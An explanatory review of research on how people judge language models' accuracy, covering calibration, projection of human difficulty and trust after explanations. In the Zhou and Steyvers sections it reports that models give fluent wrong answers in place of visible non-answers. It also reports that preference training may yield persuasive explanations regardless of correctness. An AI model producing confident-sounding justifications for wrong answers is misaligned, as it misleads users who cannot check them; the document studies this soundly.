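Outside an experiment, users at best find out whether a single answer was right, not how an AI scored on a set of 12 questions. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants learned whether each answer was right and then stated the chance that the next one would be correct.

Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The firmer a person's opinion, the less they should revise it. Someone who puts the AI's accuracy at 70%, and holds that view as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, should go up to 73% after a correct answer and down to 64% after a wrong one. To measure how firm each person's opinion was, the researchers asked at the start of every task what the person would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong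 one. People revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule.

That average combines two very different kinds of response. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the estimates had not changed at all after feedback. Those that did change moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, though this figure leaves out the cases in which people responded least. People who left their estimates unchanged may still have learned something, but rounded their answers or not bothered to move a slider from 70 to 73. Larger surprises were more likely to produce a change, which fits this reading.

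Participants' slow adjustment here is consistent with the quick adjustment in the trivia study. Each task had only ten answers, so a participant got less evidence from a whole task than Kelly and colleagues' participants got from one set.

Without feedback, people may not adjust at all. The trivia participants who got no feedback never saw the AI's answers either, so they had nothing to learn from. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had more to learn from, because they discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot that had been consistently right or consistently wrong. With feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the unreliable chatbot was at least as persuasive.

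Jones and colleagues also found that people took advice from chatbots more often than from humans, 83% of the time against 65%. This resembles the preference for AI in the trivia study, but people may have followed the chatbots because they argued better. Whether people take advice can also differ from how accurate they think the adviser is.

### What a score estimate leaves out

An estimate of an AI's total score can't show discrimination, the ability to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Someone who correctly estimates that an AI got 8 of 12 questions right might be able to name all 8, or might mistake all 4 wrong answers for correct ones. Kelly and colleagues' data can show whether people know that an AI is weaker at art than at maths, but not whether they would know which of its art answers to doubt.

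Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, collected judgements about single answers. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was correct, then found out whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots and the AI was "right" half the time, so the only useful clue was its confidence. When high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be right, the accuracy of participants' judgements rose from 62% over the first ten trials to 86% over the last ten. Participants also learned to correct for an AI that was consistently too confident (from 55% to 87%) or too cautious (from 62% to 88%). When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never really learned this pattern.

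People can therefore learn to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones when they have a good clue and immediate feedback. In this experiment, an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly from the confidence alone, but trivia answers seldom come with such a reliable clue.

The researchers acknowledge other limits of the trivia study, which used a single task and whose participants were all Mechanical Turk workers without any particular knowledge of AI. Another limit is that ChatGPT was only about two months old at the time, and many of the participants had probably never used a chatbot. The inaccurate AI got 31% of the questions about cities right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. People who have since used much better systems may start with different expectations, and could find it harder to believe that an AI would do so badly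 on these questions.

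## Inferring success from difficulty and from one earlier answer

People often form an opinion about what else a chatbot can do after seeing whether it answers one question correctly. They can also judge whether it will answer a new question correctly by how hard the question seems. Both methods work fairly well for predicting what another person can do, but they may work less well for language models.

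### Revising a forecast after one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan showed people a question and asked how likely a large language model was to answer it correctly. They then showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked for the estimate again. In the paper's notation, x is the question to forecast, x′ is the question whose answer people saw, and f is the model. The first estimate is the prior, b(x | f), and the second is the posterior, b(x | x′, f). The change is the difference between them:

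Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

For example, someone might give a model a 70% chance of answering a metabolism question correctly (the prior), see it get a chemistry question wrong, and lower the estimate to 55% (the posterior), a drop of 15 percentage points. Both estimates are forecasts, because people never saw the model's answer to the question they were judging. Vafa and colleagues call the rule people use to turn an observed answer into a new estimate the "human generalization function".

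The questions came from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, two collections used to test language models. MMLU covers 57 subjects, such as mathematics, literature and law, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks designed to be difficult for the models. Removing the longest questions and six tasks that people would have struggled to understand left 16,347 questions from 79 tasks. Each participant was paid $2.50 to judge 15 pairs of questions on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies.

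Participants knew the answers came from a language model but not which one, so their first estimates reflect what they expected of language models in general.

### Which answers change people's minds

In a pilot survey with randomly chosen pairs of questions, people mostly gave the same estimate before and after seeing how the model answered the other question. This is unsurprising, since two questions drawn from 79 tasks seldom have much in common, and a model's answer about a sitcom, for example, is little evidence of how well it does arithmetic.

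Asking about random pairs would have wasted most of the participants' time, so Vafa and colleagues ran their survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. They took most of the next stage's pairs from the 10% most likely to do so, according to BERT's predictions, and the rest from the other 90%, so that they wouldn't test only the kinds of pairs that had worked before. Statisticians call this a bandit method.

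The seven stages produced 18,480 examples. For a final test, the researchers collected at least eight responses to each of 492 more pairs and counted the majority response as one example, which brings the total to 18,972.

BERT predicted fairly well whether a pair of questions in this test would change the majority's estimate, with an AUC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance). A predictor given only whether the model had answered x′ correctly reached 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. The text of the questions therefore helped predict people's reactions, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that people generalise in consistent ways.

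The choice of test pairs probably inflates that figure. Two thirds came from the 1% of pairs that the bandit method rated most likely to change an estimate, and one third from the 1% it rated least likely. Of all the test pairs, 43% changed the majority's estimate. If none of those came from the bottom group, a predictor that knew only which group each pair belonged to would have an AUC of 0.79. Much of BERT's success may therefore come from distinguishing obviously related questions from obviously unrelated ones. BERT also predicted only whether estimates would change, not by how much.

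Vafa and colleagues use an uneven comparison to suggest that language models lose some of the information needed for this task as they get larger. GPT-4 had an AUC of only 0.64 and GPT-3.5 one of 0.54, but both were given only ten examples in their prompts, while BERT was trained on all 18,480. Among the models trained on the full set, the larger version of Llama 2 (0.79) did better than the smaller one (0.76).

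People were more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average revision chance of 0.46 when the model being judged had got x′ wrong and 0.32 when it had got x′ right. Both figures may be too high because the researchers had trained BERT on pairs selected for changing people's estimates, but the survey responses showed the same pattern. This difference need not be a bias, since Bayes' rule prescribes a larger revision after a failure for someone who expects the model to succeed.

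The difficulty of x′ also seemed to matter. In one example, BERT predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect estimates for a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer probably would. One participant explained a revision by saying, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

### How a more accurate model can cause more mistakes

These estimates matter because people use them to decide which questions to give to a model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn before it.

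Suppose a user has ten questions of each kind. After trying the first model, the user correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic, gives it only the ten arithmetic questions, and gets ten right answers. After trying the second, the user wrongly concludes that it is good at all mathematics and gives it all thirty questions. It gets twenty right, an accuracy of 67% compared with the first model's 100%, even though it can answer every question the first model can.

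The second model supplies ten extra right answers and ten wrong ones, so the user is worse off with it if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. Otherwise, it is at least as good as the first model, even though it is unpredictable.

To include this trade-off when they scored real models, Vafa and colleagues used a weighted accuracy. For a single question, with y equal to 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b standing for the person's posterior, it is

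score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

When the model is right, the score is the person's belief in it. When the model is wrong, the score is the person's doubt, multiplied by α. The researchers average this over many pairs and divide by the highest possible average, so the result lies between 0 and 1. For a single decision, using the model has an expected value of b and not using it has an expected value of α(1 − b). The person should therefore use it when

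b ≥ α / (1 + α)

With α = 1, the threshold for use is 50%. With α = 99, it is 99%, as might suit someone who wants medical advice. These are the results for six of the eight models that the researchers scored:

| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.517 | 0.384 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
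| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% threshold but the worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a small model from 2023, was the best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads people to use them for questions the models get wrong.

The ranking is weaker evidence for this than it appears. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst scores differ by only 0.013. The researchers estimated each score from 500 random pairs and published the scores without margins of error. If GPT-4 got a quarter of the questions wrong, its score at 99% depends almost entirely on about 125 questions.

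Vafa and colleagues also simulated people's beliefs, using BERT's predictions, because nobody had judged most of the possible pairs. Where BERT predicted no change, they kept the posterior equal to the prior. Otherwise, they scaled it according to the predicted change and the average posteriors that respondents had given after right and wrong answers.

The published scores allow a rough check of how well these simulated beliefs matched the models' results. At a threshold of 99%, the score is close to the average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. By this estimate, the simulated people gave Alpaca about a 61% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and GPT-4 about 63%. If GPT-4 answered between 70% and 80% of the questions correctly, the two scores in the table imply an average belief of 62% to 65% on the questions it got right. That is almost the same as on the questions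 it got wrong, so the simulated people could hardly tell the two groups of questions apart.

The "false confidence" could then arise simply because GPT-4 gives more right answers. The simulated people saw more of them and raised their estimates, even for questions it would get wrong. Any more accurate model would have the same effect unless people could tell which questions to doubt. Real people may be better at that than the simulation, which replaced much of what they thought about particular questions with averages.

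The score also has a weakness at the 50% threshold, where it rewards exaggeration because it equals one minus the absolute difference between belief and outcome. Someone who was certain that GPT-4 would answer every question correctly would have received a score equal to GPT-4's accuracy, which was probably well above 0.569. But when Vafa and colleagues repeated the analysis with a weighted log loss, GPT-4 again came first at 50% and last at 99%.

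A smaller test in the same paper used only real people's estimates. Participants judged 585 pairs of questions about school chemistry and logic puzzles. Their estimates were better calibrated for people than for language models. When participants were confident of success, people were more often right than language models, and when participants expected failure, people were more often wrong. Prejudice about AI can't explain the difference, because participants knew that the answers they saw came from either people or AI systems, but not which. More likely, they relied on patterns that hold better for people than for language models. However, the test covered only two subjects, and the human answers came from just 15 people.

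### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

One such pattern is that a person who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied whether people apply it to AI, a tendency they call human projection. They describe a question's perceived difficulty for the AI as a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

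When λ = 0, people judge the AI by how hard tasks actually are for it, and when λ = 1, they judge it as they would another person.

The researchers used 414 multiple-choice maths questions from TIMSS, an international series of school tests. About 42 adults answered each question, and its difficulty was defined as the share who got it wrong. The adults got 67% right on average, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82%. ChatGPT got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly every adult had solved. How hard people found a question was therefore almost useless for predicting whether ChatGPT would get it right.

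Another 911 people then forecast ChatGPT's success, and 222 forecast the success of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten of the questions and, without seeing the answer from ChatGPT or the other person, stated the percentage chance that it was correct. They earned up to 10 cents per forecast under a rule meant to pay the most for honest forecasts. Neither group knew about the other, so participants weren't prompted to compare people with AI.

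On average, participants forecast a success rate of 80% for ChatGPT, close to the actual 82%. But their forecasts were too high for some questions and too low for others.

| | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for another person | about 85% | about 30% |
| Forecast for ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual success | about 80% | about 80% |

Forecasts for ChatGPT fell by about 3 points for every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of adults who failed a question, when they should have stayed level. Forecasts for another person fell by nearly 7 points. People therefore expected too much of ChatGPT on easy questions and too little on hard ones.

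Many forecasts were also too certain. Participants gave ChatGPT exactly a 100% chance of being correct in 43% of cases, compared with 14% for people. Underestimating ChatGPT on hard questions and being too certain both worsen the Brier score, but not disastrously. If ChatGPT has an 82% chance of being correct on every question, someone who always forecasts 82% has an expected penalty of 0.148. Forecasting 65% on a hard question raises it to 0.177, and forecasting 100% raises it to 0.18.

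Forecasts may have dropped less for ChatGPT because people projected human difficulty onto it only partly, or because they projected it fully but thought ChatGPT was very good at maths. To separate these explanations, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. Their forecasts for other people fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, close to the figure for ChatGPT. This favours the idea that people imagined ChatGPT as a strong human student, although this tenth was only about 22 people.

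### What an easy failure reveals

If an AI did resemble a human student, then an easy mistake should count heavily against it. Item response theory, which the trivia study used to separate ability from difficulty, shows why. Suppose an AI is either strong, with an ability of 2, or weak, with an ability of 0, and both are equally likely. On an easy question with a difficulty of −1, the strong AI has a 95% chance of success and the weak one 73%. On a hard question with a difficulty of 3, the chances are 27% and 5%. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that the AI is the strong one:

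| What the person sees | Chance that the AI is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Success on the easy question | 57% |
| Failure on the hard question | 43% |
| Success on the hard question | 85% |
| Failure on the easy question | 15% |

Successes on easy questions and failures on hard ones are nearly uninformative about an AI's ability, because capable and weak AIs would both produce them. This reasoning is sound as long as people correctly judge how hard each question is for the AI. If a question that people find easy is no easier than others for the AI, failing it shouldn't count against the AI more than any other failure.

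In the second part of the experiment, about 800 people in the ChatGPT group forecast ChatGPT's success on one of ten very hard questions. They then learned whether it had answered a different question correctly and revised their forecasts. The slopes Dreyfuss and Raux fitted to these revisions imply that a success on a hard question raised forecasts by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and that a failure on an easy question lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both effects are in the direction that projection predicts. Participants who forecast other people's success reacted in the same way, but more strongly.

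Relying on human difficulty was arguably reasonable, since participants had no record of ChatGPT's results and so could not learn from it that human difficulty was a poor guide. Dreyfuss and Raux describe projection as a response to limited information rather than a simple bias. They also say that their figures for ChatGPT, which come from an older model, are not a general claim about AI and human difficulty. If a model solved almost all of these questions, the same forecasts would be slightly too low for the easy ones and much too low for the hard ones.

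Researchers may be prone to the same inference. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) examines the use of language models in place of human participants. It argues that when a model's responses resemble human judgements, researchers can come to expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would. The paper offers this as a warning and does not measure how often researchers do so.

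### All or nothing

Projection also affects which tasks people give to an AI. Suppose a company uses an AI only for tasks that people find hard, and the AI does better at them than people do. A manager who projects human difficulty concludes that the AI is generally more able than people, and so must also be better at the easy tasks. The company then gives it all the tasks. If the AI had done worse than people on the hard tasks, the same reasoning would have led the company to stop using it. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, under full projection, using the AI for only one kind of task is never a stable outcome, even when it would be the best choice.

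They tested this in August 2024 with 117 people and two sets of maths problems. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best plan was therefore to give the AI only the high-school problems. In each of 60 practice rounds, participants chose a person or the AI to solve a problem, then learned whether their choice had solved it. They then decided who should do ten final problems of each kind.

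Half of the participants saw an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers, and the other half saw a "black box" without any human features. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the black box to discourage projection. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything and 55% chose the best plan. In the black-box group, 15% gave the AI everything and 73% chose the best plan.

Giving everything to the AI was a fairly small mistake. It would yield an average of 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 under the best plan and 10.1 with people alone. The researchers had also picked success rates that would make overuse likely.

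In an earlier sample of 309 people, who were not told the school level of the problems, the black box also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it did not increase the share who chose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many of these participants had misjudged which problems people find harder, so they ran the smaller study with the levels stated. Overuse fell in both studies, but people's choices improved only in the smaller one, with a p-value of 0.046.

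They found a related effect outside maths, with a chatbot called Dewey that answers parents' questions. About 900 current and expecting parents saw real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood a question and given a useless answer. Some mistakes were understandable because the answer was on a related subject, such as advice on where to install a car seat when a parent asks which one to buy. Others were bizarre, such as advice on baby food in reply to the same question. Parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless, but the bizarre ones lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen bizarre mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones.

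Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey's strange mistakes were misleading because Dewey is highly accurate overall. But one chatbot can't show whether strange mistakes are a bad sign in general. That would require comparing many chatbots to see whether those that make strange mistakes also make more mistakes.

### How well human difficulty predicts an AI's mistakes

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. In almost every case, the models were right less often on questions that people consider harder. ChatGPT's similar accuracy on easy and hard school maths questions is therefore not typical of language models.

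The paper, which appeared in *Nature*, covers five kinds of task:

| Task | Number of questions | What stands for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | How often one has to carry a digit |
| Unscrambling a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Naming the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | How little known the given city is |
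| Science, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings of difficulty |
| Reformatting or editing information | 730 | Length of the text and amount of change |

The researchers chose these measures by asking people on Prolific how hard they found examples of the tasks, then keeping the measures that best matched participants' expectations. They converted each measure to a scale from 0 to 100, representing the percentage of people whom participants expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and unscrambling a 16-letter word scores 97. The scale therefore reflects perceived difficulty, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux counted how many adults actually failed. Many of the questions have high values because most participants were not experts.

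The kind of difficulty may explain why the two studies disagree. A sum with more digits to carry takes more steps, and a longer word has more possible arrangements of its letters, whether a person or a model is solving the problem. But adults often fail high-school maths questions because they left school long ago. That reason doesn't apply to a language model, so the questions need not be hard for it. If this is right, people should use difficulty as a cue when a task is long or intricate, and distrust it when a task merely requires knowledge that most people lack or have forgotten.

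Even where difficulty was a good predictor, Zhou and colleagues found no difficulty level at which users could fully trust the models. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions of any task, after the researchers corrected for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and still failed some of the easiest. The clearest exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. The researchers call the mismatch between a question's difficulty and a model's success "difficulty discordance". For example, a user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers will reasonably trust it with 3913 + 92, but may get a wrong answer.

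A model's success can correlate strongly with difficulty even if the model gets some easy questions wrong. If its accuracy declines steadily from 90% on the easiest questions to 10% on the hardest, difficulty predicts its success very well, but someone who trusts its answers to the easiest questions will still be wrong one time in ten. Zhou and colleagues' measure of concordance is highest for a model that gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it.

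That measure captures whether users can tell where to stop trusting a model, not how good the model is. A model that was right 95% of the time at every level of difficulty would score badly, because its rare mistakes would be as likely on easy questions as on hard ones. Most users would still prefer it to a model that answered every question correctly up to the middle of the difficulty scale and none beyond it. The larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers overall, so "less reliable" in the paper's title should not be read as "less accurate overall".

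The second reason for the title is that newer models gave fewer non-answers. Earlier models often failed to give a proper answer, but users could at least see that they had failed. Models trained to follow instructions did this much less, and GPT-4 almost never did. A mix of right answers and plausible wrong ones replaced the non-answers. The models also didn't decline to answer much more often as questions got harder, so a confident reply to a hard question didn't indicate that the model could answer it correctly.

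Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, and acknowledge that these may behave differently. In an accompanying note, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues give dozens of examples, which they call anecdotal, of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These hand-picked examples show that such failures still happened in 2024, but not how often, and the models are now about two years old. Later work includes *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for how predictable language models' scores are.

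### Whether people catch the mistakes they don't foresee

A poor forecast does less harm if people recognise a wrong answer when they see it. In a second human study, Zhou and colleagues showed participants the models' answers and asked whether each was correct, incorrect or not really an answer. Participants could also say they were unsure. These judgements are answer ratings, but they are categories rather than probabilities, so they don't measure how confident people were.

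Accepting a wrong answer as correct, the dangerous error, was rare for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Both are simple to check, since anyone can redo a short sum or compare a word's letters with those in the puzzle. For the other tasks, Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which people could safely rely on their own checking.

Participants also didn't reject a larger share of answers to harder questions, even though they could recognise a hard question and the models made more mistakes on them. By contrast, the forecasts that Dreyfuss and Raux collected fell steeply with difficulty. People may reasonably doubt an AI system's ability to answer a hard question, then drop that doubt once they see a fluent answer. However, the two studies used different tasks, models and scales, and neither asked the same person to judge a question both before and after seeing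 the answer.

Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, says in the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision is not the solution to these errors. The study supports this for people without special knowledge who check answers to questions they couldn't have answered themselves. It is weaker evidence about experts, and the anagram results show that even non-experts can supervise a model well when a right answer is hard to find but easy to verify.

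## Rating an answer after reading the model's explanation

Zhou and colleagues asked people only whether each answer was correct, while Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely it was to be correct. Their study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. In the first experiment, Steyvers and colleagues measured the calibration gap and the discrimination gap for the models' default explanations, before altering any to sound more or less certain.

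### How the experiment worked

The model first answered a question, and the researchers recorded its confidence. It answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and trivia questions with a few words, typically two. In a second prompt, the researchers gave the model the question and its answer and asked it to explain the answer.

Participants read the question and the explanation, then rated the answer. For multiple-choice questions, they also chose an answer themselves afterward, using the explanation and what they already knew. The trivia group skipped this step because the researchers didn't want people to look the answers up.

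The 122 participants were native English speakers living in the US, recruited through Prolific. Each rated 40 answers from one model: GPT-3.5 (41 participants), PaLM 2 (39) or GPT-4o mini (42). (The paper's tables label the last one "GPT-4o", but the researchers used the smaller version.) The GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 groups saw questions from ten MMLU subjects, including high-school physics and world history, and the GPT-4o mini group saw trivia questions on seven topics. Each group's questions came from a pool of about 350, so each question received about five ratings. The researchers included many questions on which the model had low confidence. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of its pool correctly, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o mini 63%.

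| Model | ECE of people's ratings | ECE of model confidence | AUC of people's ratings | AUC of model confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.104 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.154 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.141 | 0.593 | 0.781 |

### How far people overestimated the models

People's ratings of GPT-3.5's answers were off by an average of 26 percentage points, while the model's own confidence was off by 10. The difference between these errors, called the calibration gap, was therefore 16.0 percentage points for GPT-3.5, and it was 13.7 for PaLM 2. On these questions, the models' token probabilities matched their accuracy much more closely than people's ratings did after reading the explanations.

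Because ECE gives no direction, Steyvers and colleagues also report an overconfidence error. It counts only the bins in which confidence was higher than accuracy, and multiplies each excess by the confidence:

overconfidence error = Σ (n / N) × c × max(0, c − a)

As in the ECE formula, c is a bin's average confidence and a is its accuracy. Since c is never more than 1, the result can't be larger than the part of the ECE that comes from overconfidence. The result was 0.220 for people who rated GPT-3.5 and 0.229 for people who rated PaLM 2, so overconfidence accounts for at least 83% of the ECE for GPT-3.5 and at least 79% for PaLM 2.

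These figures also limit how far the average rating can have been from the model's accuracy. With GPT-3.5, the overconfident bins contributed at least 0.220 to the ECE and the underconfident bins at most 0.044, so the average rating must have been between 17.6 and 26.4 percentage points above the model's accuracy. For PaLM 2, the range is 16.7 to 29.1 points. If 55% of the GPT-3.5 answers that participants saw were right, as in the full pool, participants rated those answers, on average, between 73% and 81% likely to be right.

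### Why the calibration gap is small for short answers

With trivia, the calibration gap was only 0.024, but this doesn't mean that people could tell how confident GPT-4o mini was from its explanations. The model's confidence was also poorly calibrated on these questions, but it was mostly too low, while people's ratings tended to be too high. It averaged about 50%, because the researchers had picked equal numbers of questions from each quarter of the confidence scale, yet 63% of the answers were right. The model's overconfidence error was only 0.008, compared with 0.084 for people.

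The calibration gap is the difference between two ECEs, so it compares the sizes of two errors and ignores their directions. Suppose a model reports 60% confidence in answers that are right 75% of the time, and readers rate the same answers at 90%. Both have an ECE of 0.15, so the calibration gap is zero even though the readers' confidence is 30 points higher than the model's.

People's ECE was also lower for trivia than for the multiple-choice questions, but this may have little to do with better judgement. Because the models differed in accuracy, someone who rated every answer at 75% would have an ECE of 0.12 on GPT-4o mini's answers, 0.20 on GPT-3.5's and 0.25 on PaLM 2's. The participants' ECEs are in the same order and about as far apart.

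It is less clear how much people overestimated GPT-4o mini. The calculation used for GPT-3.5 puts their average rating between 0.3 and 16.5 points above the model's accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people consistently overestimated all three models, and their university repeats this in its announcement of the study (UC Irvine, 2025). The evidence is strong for the multiple-choice questions, but the published totals for trivia would also fit an average rating that was almost exactly right, with some answers rated too high and others too low.

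### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The discrimination gap was large for all three models, at 0.162 for GPT-3.5, 0.144 for PaLM 2 and 0.188 for GPT-4o mini. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same model, participants rated the right one higher about 59% or 60% of the time. The model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. (Despite the formula printed in the paper, these figures probably count ties as half, since the researchers say they used the Mann–Whitney statistic, which normally does.)

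This gap is harder to close than the calibration gap. A warning that the model is wrong nearly half the time might have led everyone in the GPT-3.5 group to lower their ratings by 20 points. That would have removed most of the overconfidence, but it wouldn't have helped anyone decide which answers to look up.

In UC Irvine's announcement, Steyvers describes "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know". The experiment can't show whether the explanations contained too few clues to an answer's correctness or the participants missed them. If the explanations for wrong answers are as detailed and fluent as those for right answers, a reader who doesn't know the subject has little basis for telling them apart. If experts or another language model had rated the same explanations, their AUC would have given some idea of how many clues the explanations contained.

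Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations might sound surer than the model's confidence warrants. Companies train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations, so models may learn to write convincing ones whether or not the answer is right. It may also be that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. The researchers compare this to how people think better of an option after choosing it.

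The design probably made the problem worse. The prompt gave the model its own answer and asked for an explanation, so participants read a justification written after the fact rather than the working that led to the answer. The model was therefore less likely to mention doubts or change its answer. When a model works through a problem before answering, its text may include hesitation, backtracking or contradictions, which readers could use to judge whether the answer is correct.

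Justifications can sway people even on questions they could answer themselves. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human judgements of the plausibility of answers to multiple-choice common-sense questions. On average, a language model's arguments for an answer raised its ratings, and arguments against it lowered them. People can judge common sense without help, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the only reason explanations persuade them.

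### What people answered

After rating an answer to a multiple-choice question, participants chose their own answer. Steyvers and colleagues report percentages for these choices across all 200 people in the multiple-choice groups, including 120 from a second experiment who read altered explanations.

People chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, the model was right 39% of the time, and neither was right 28% of the time. Disagreeing with the model therefore lowered their overall accuracy by about one percentage point. They scored 51% with GPT-3.5, which scored 52% on the same questions, and 45% with PaLM 2, which scored 47%.

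When participants disagreed with the model, they chose the right answer in 33 of every 100 cases, slightly fewer than the model's 39. They weren't guessing, because the model was wrong in 61 of those cases and a random pick from the other three options would have been right in only about 20. They could also tell to some extent when the model was wrong, since it was right on 39% of the answers they rejected and about 52% of those they kept. This fits an AUC slightly above chance. However, they often didn't know which answer was right when they rejected the model's.

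Choosing the model's answer 82% of the time was sensible. In an earlier test that the researchers cite, Mechanical Turk workers without special knowledge scored 35% on similar questions, well below either model. People can also choose the model's answer without rating it highly. Someone who gives the model's option a 40% chance of being correct and each of the other three 20% should still choose the model's option. A person could choose every answer PaLM 2 gave, rate each at 50%, and be almost perfectly calibrated.

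The choices therefore can't show how much people overestimated the models. Overestimation would have mattered more if participants had been able to look up an answer or leave the question blank. In everyday use, someone who wrongly believes an answer has an 80% chance of being right may not check it.

### Limits of the experiment

Most participants were not experts. Steyvers and colleagues expected this and considered it useful, because people who can't answer a question themselves have to judge the explanation. Many users are in the same position, but a doctor reading a medical answer or a programmer reading code is not. Experts may well be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but this experiment gives no figure for them.

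The researchers averaged the AUCs of individual participants, but they calculated ECE for each group as a whole, so errors by different people can cancel out. Suppose two participants each rate the same number of answers as 80% likely to be right, but 95% of the answers rated by the first are right and only 65% of those rated by the second. Each is off by 15 points, but their combined ratings look perfectly calibrated. The typical individual may therefore have been worse calibrated than the table suggests.

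Individual figures would also have been misleading, because with only 40 ratings per person, almost everyone would have looked badly calibrated. Dividing 40 ratings into ten bins leaves about four per bin. If a perfectly calibrated person rated four answers at 50%, the share that were right would still differ from 50% by an average of 19 points by chance.

All the questions also had short answers that were clearly right or wrong. The researchers leave open whether the results apply to longer answers, which can be partly right. The probability that a longer answer is correct may not have a clear meaning unless the reader splits the answer into separate claims.

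### Later studies with reasoning and sources

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. In the closest later studies, people see other kinds of output, such as a model's reasoning or links to sources, and give a verdict, a choice or a rating on a scale rather than a probability that the model's answer is correct. This allows a rough comparison of discrimination, but not of calibration.

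In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how well people judge a model's answers after seeing different kinds of explanation. They used DeepSeek R1, which writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers, and hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates each judged eight answers, half of them right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one kind of explanation: the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

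Participants said whether they thought the answer was correct, then rated their confidence in that judgement from 1 ("highly unlikely") to 7 ("highly likely"). These labels don't fit a question about confidence. Someone who had rejected an answer might choose 7 to say they were sure, or 1 to say the answer was unlikely to be right, so their ratings can't reliably be converted into probabilities.

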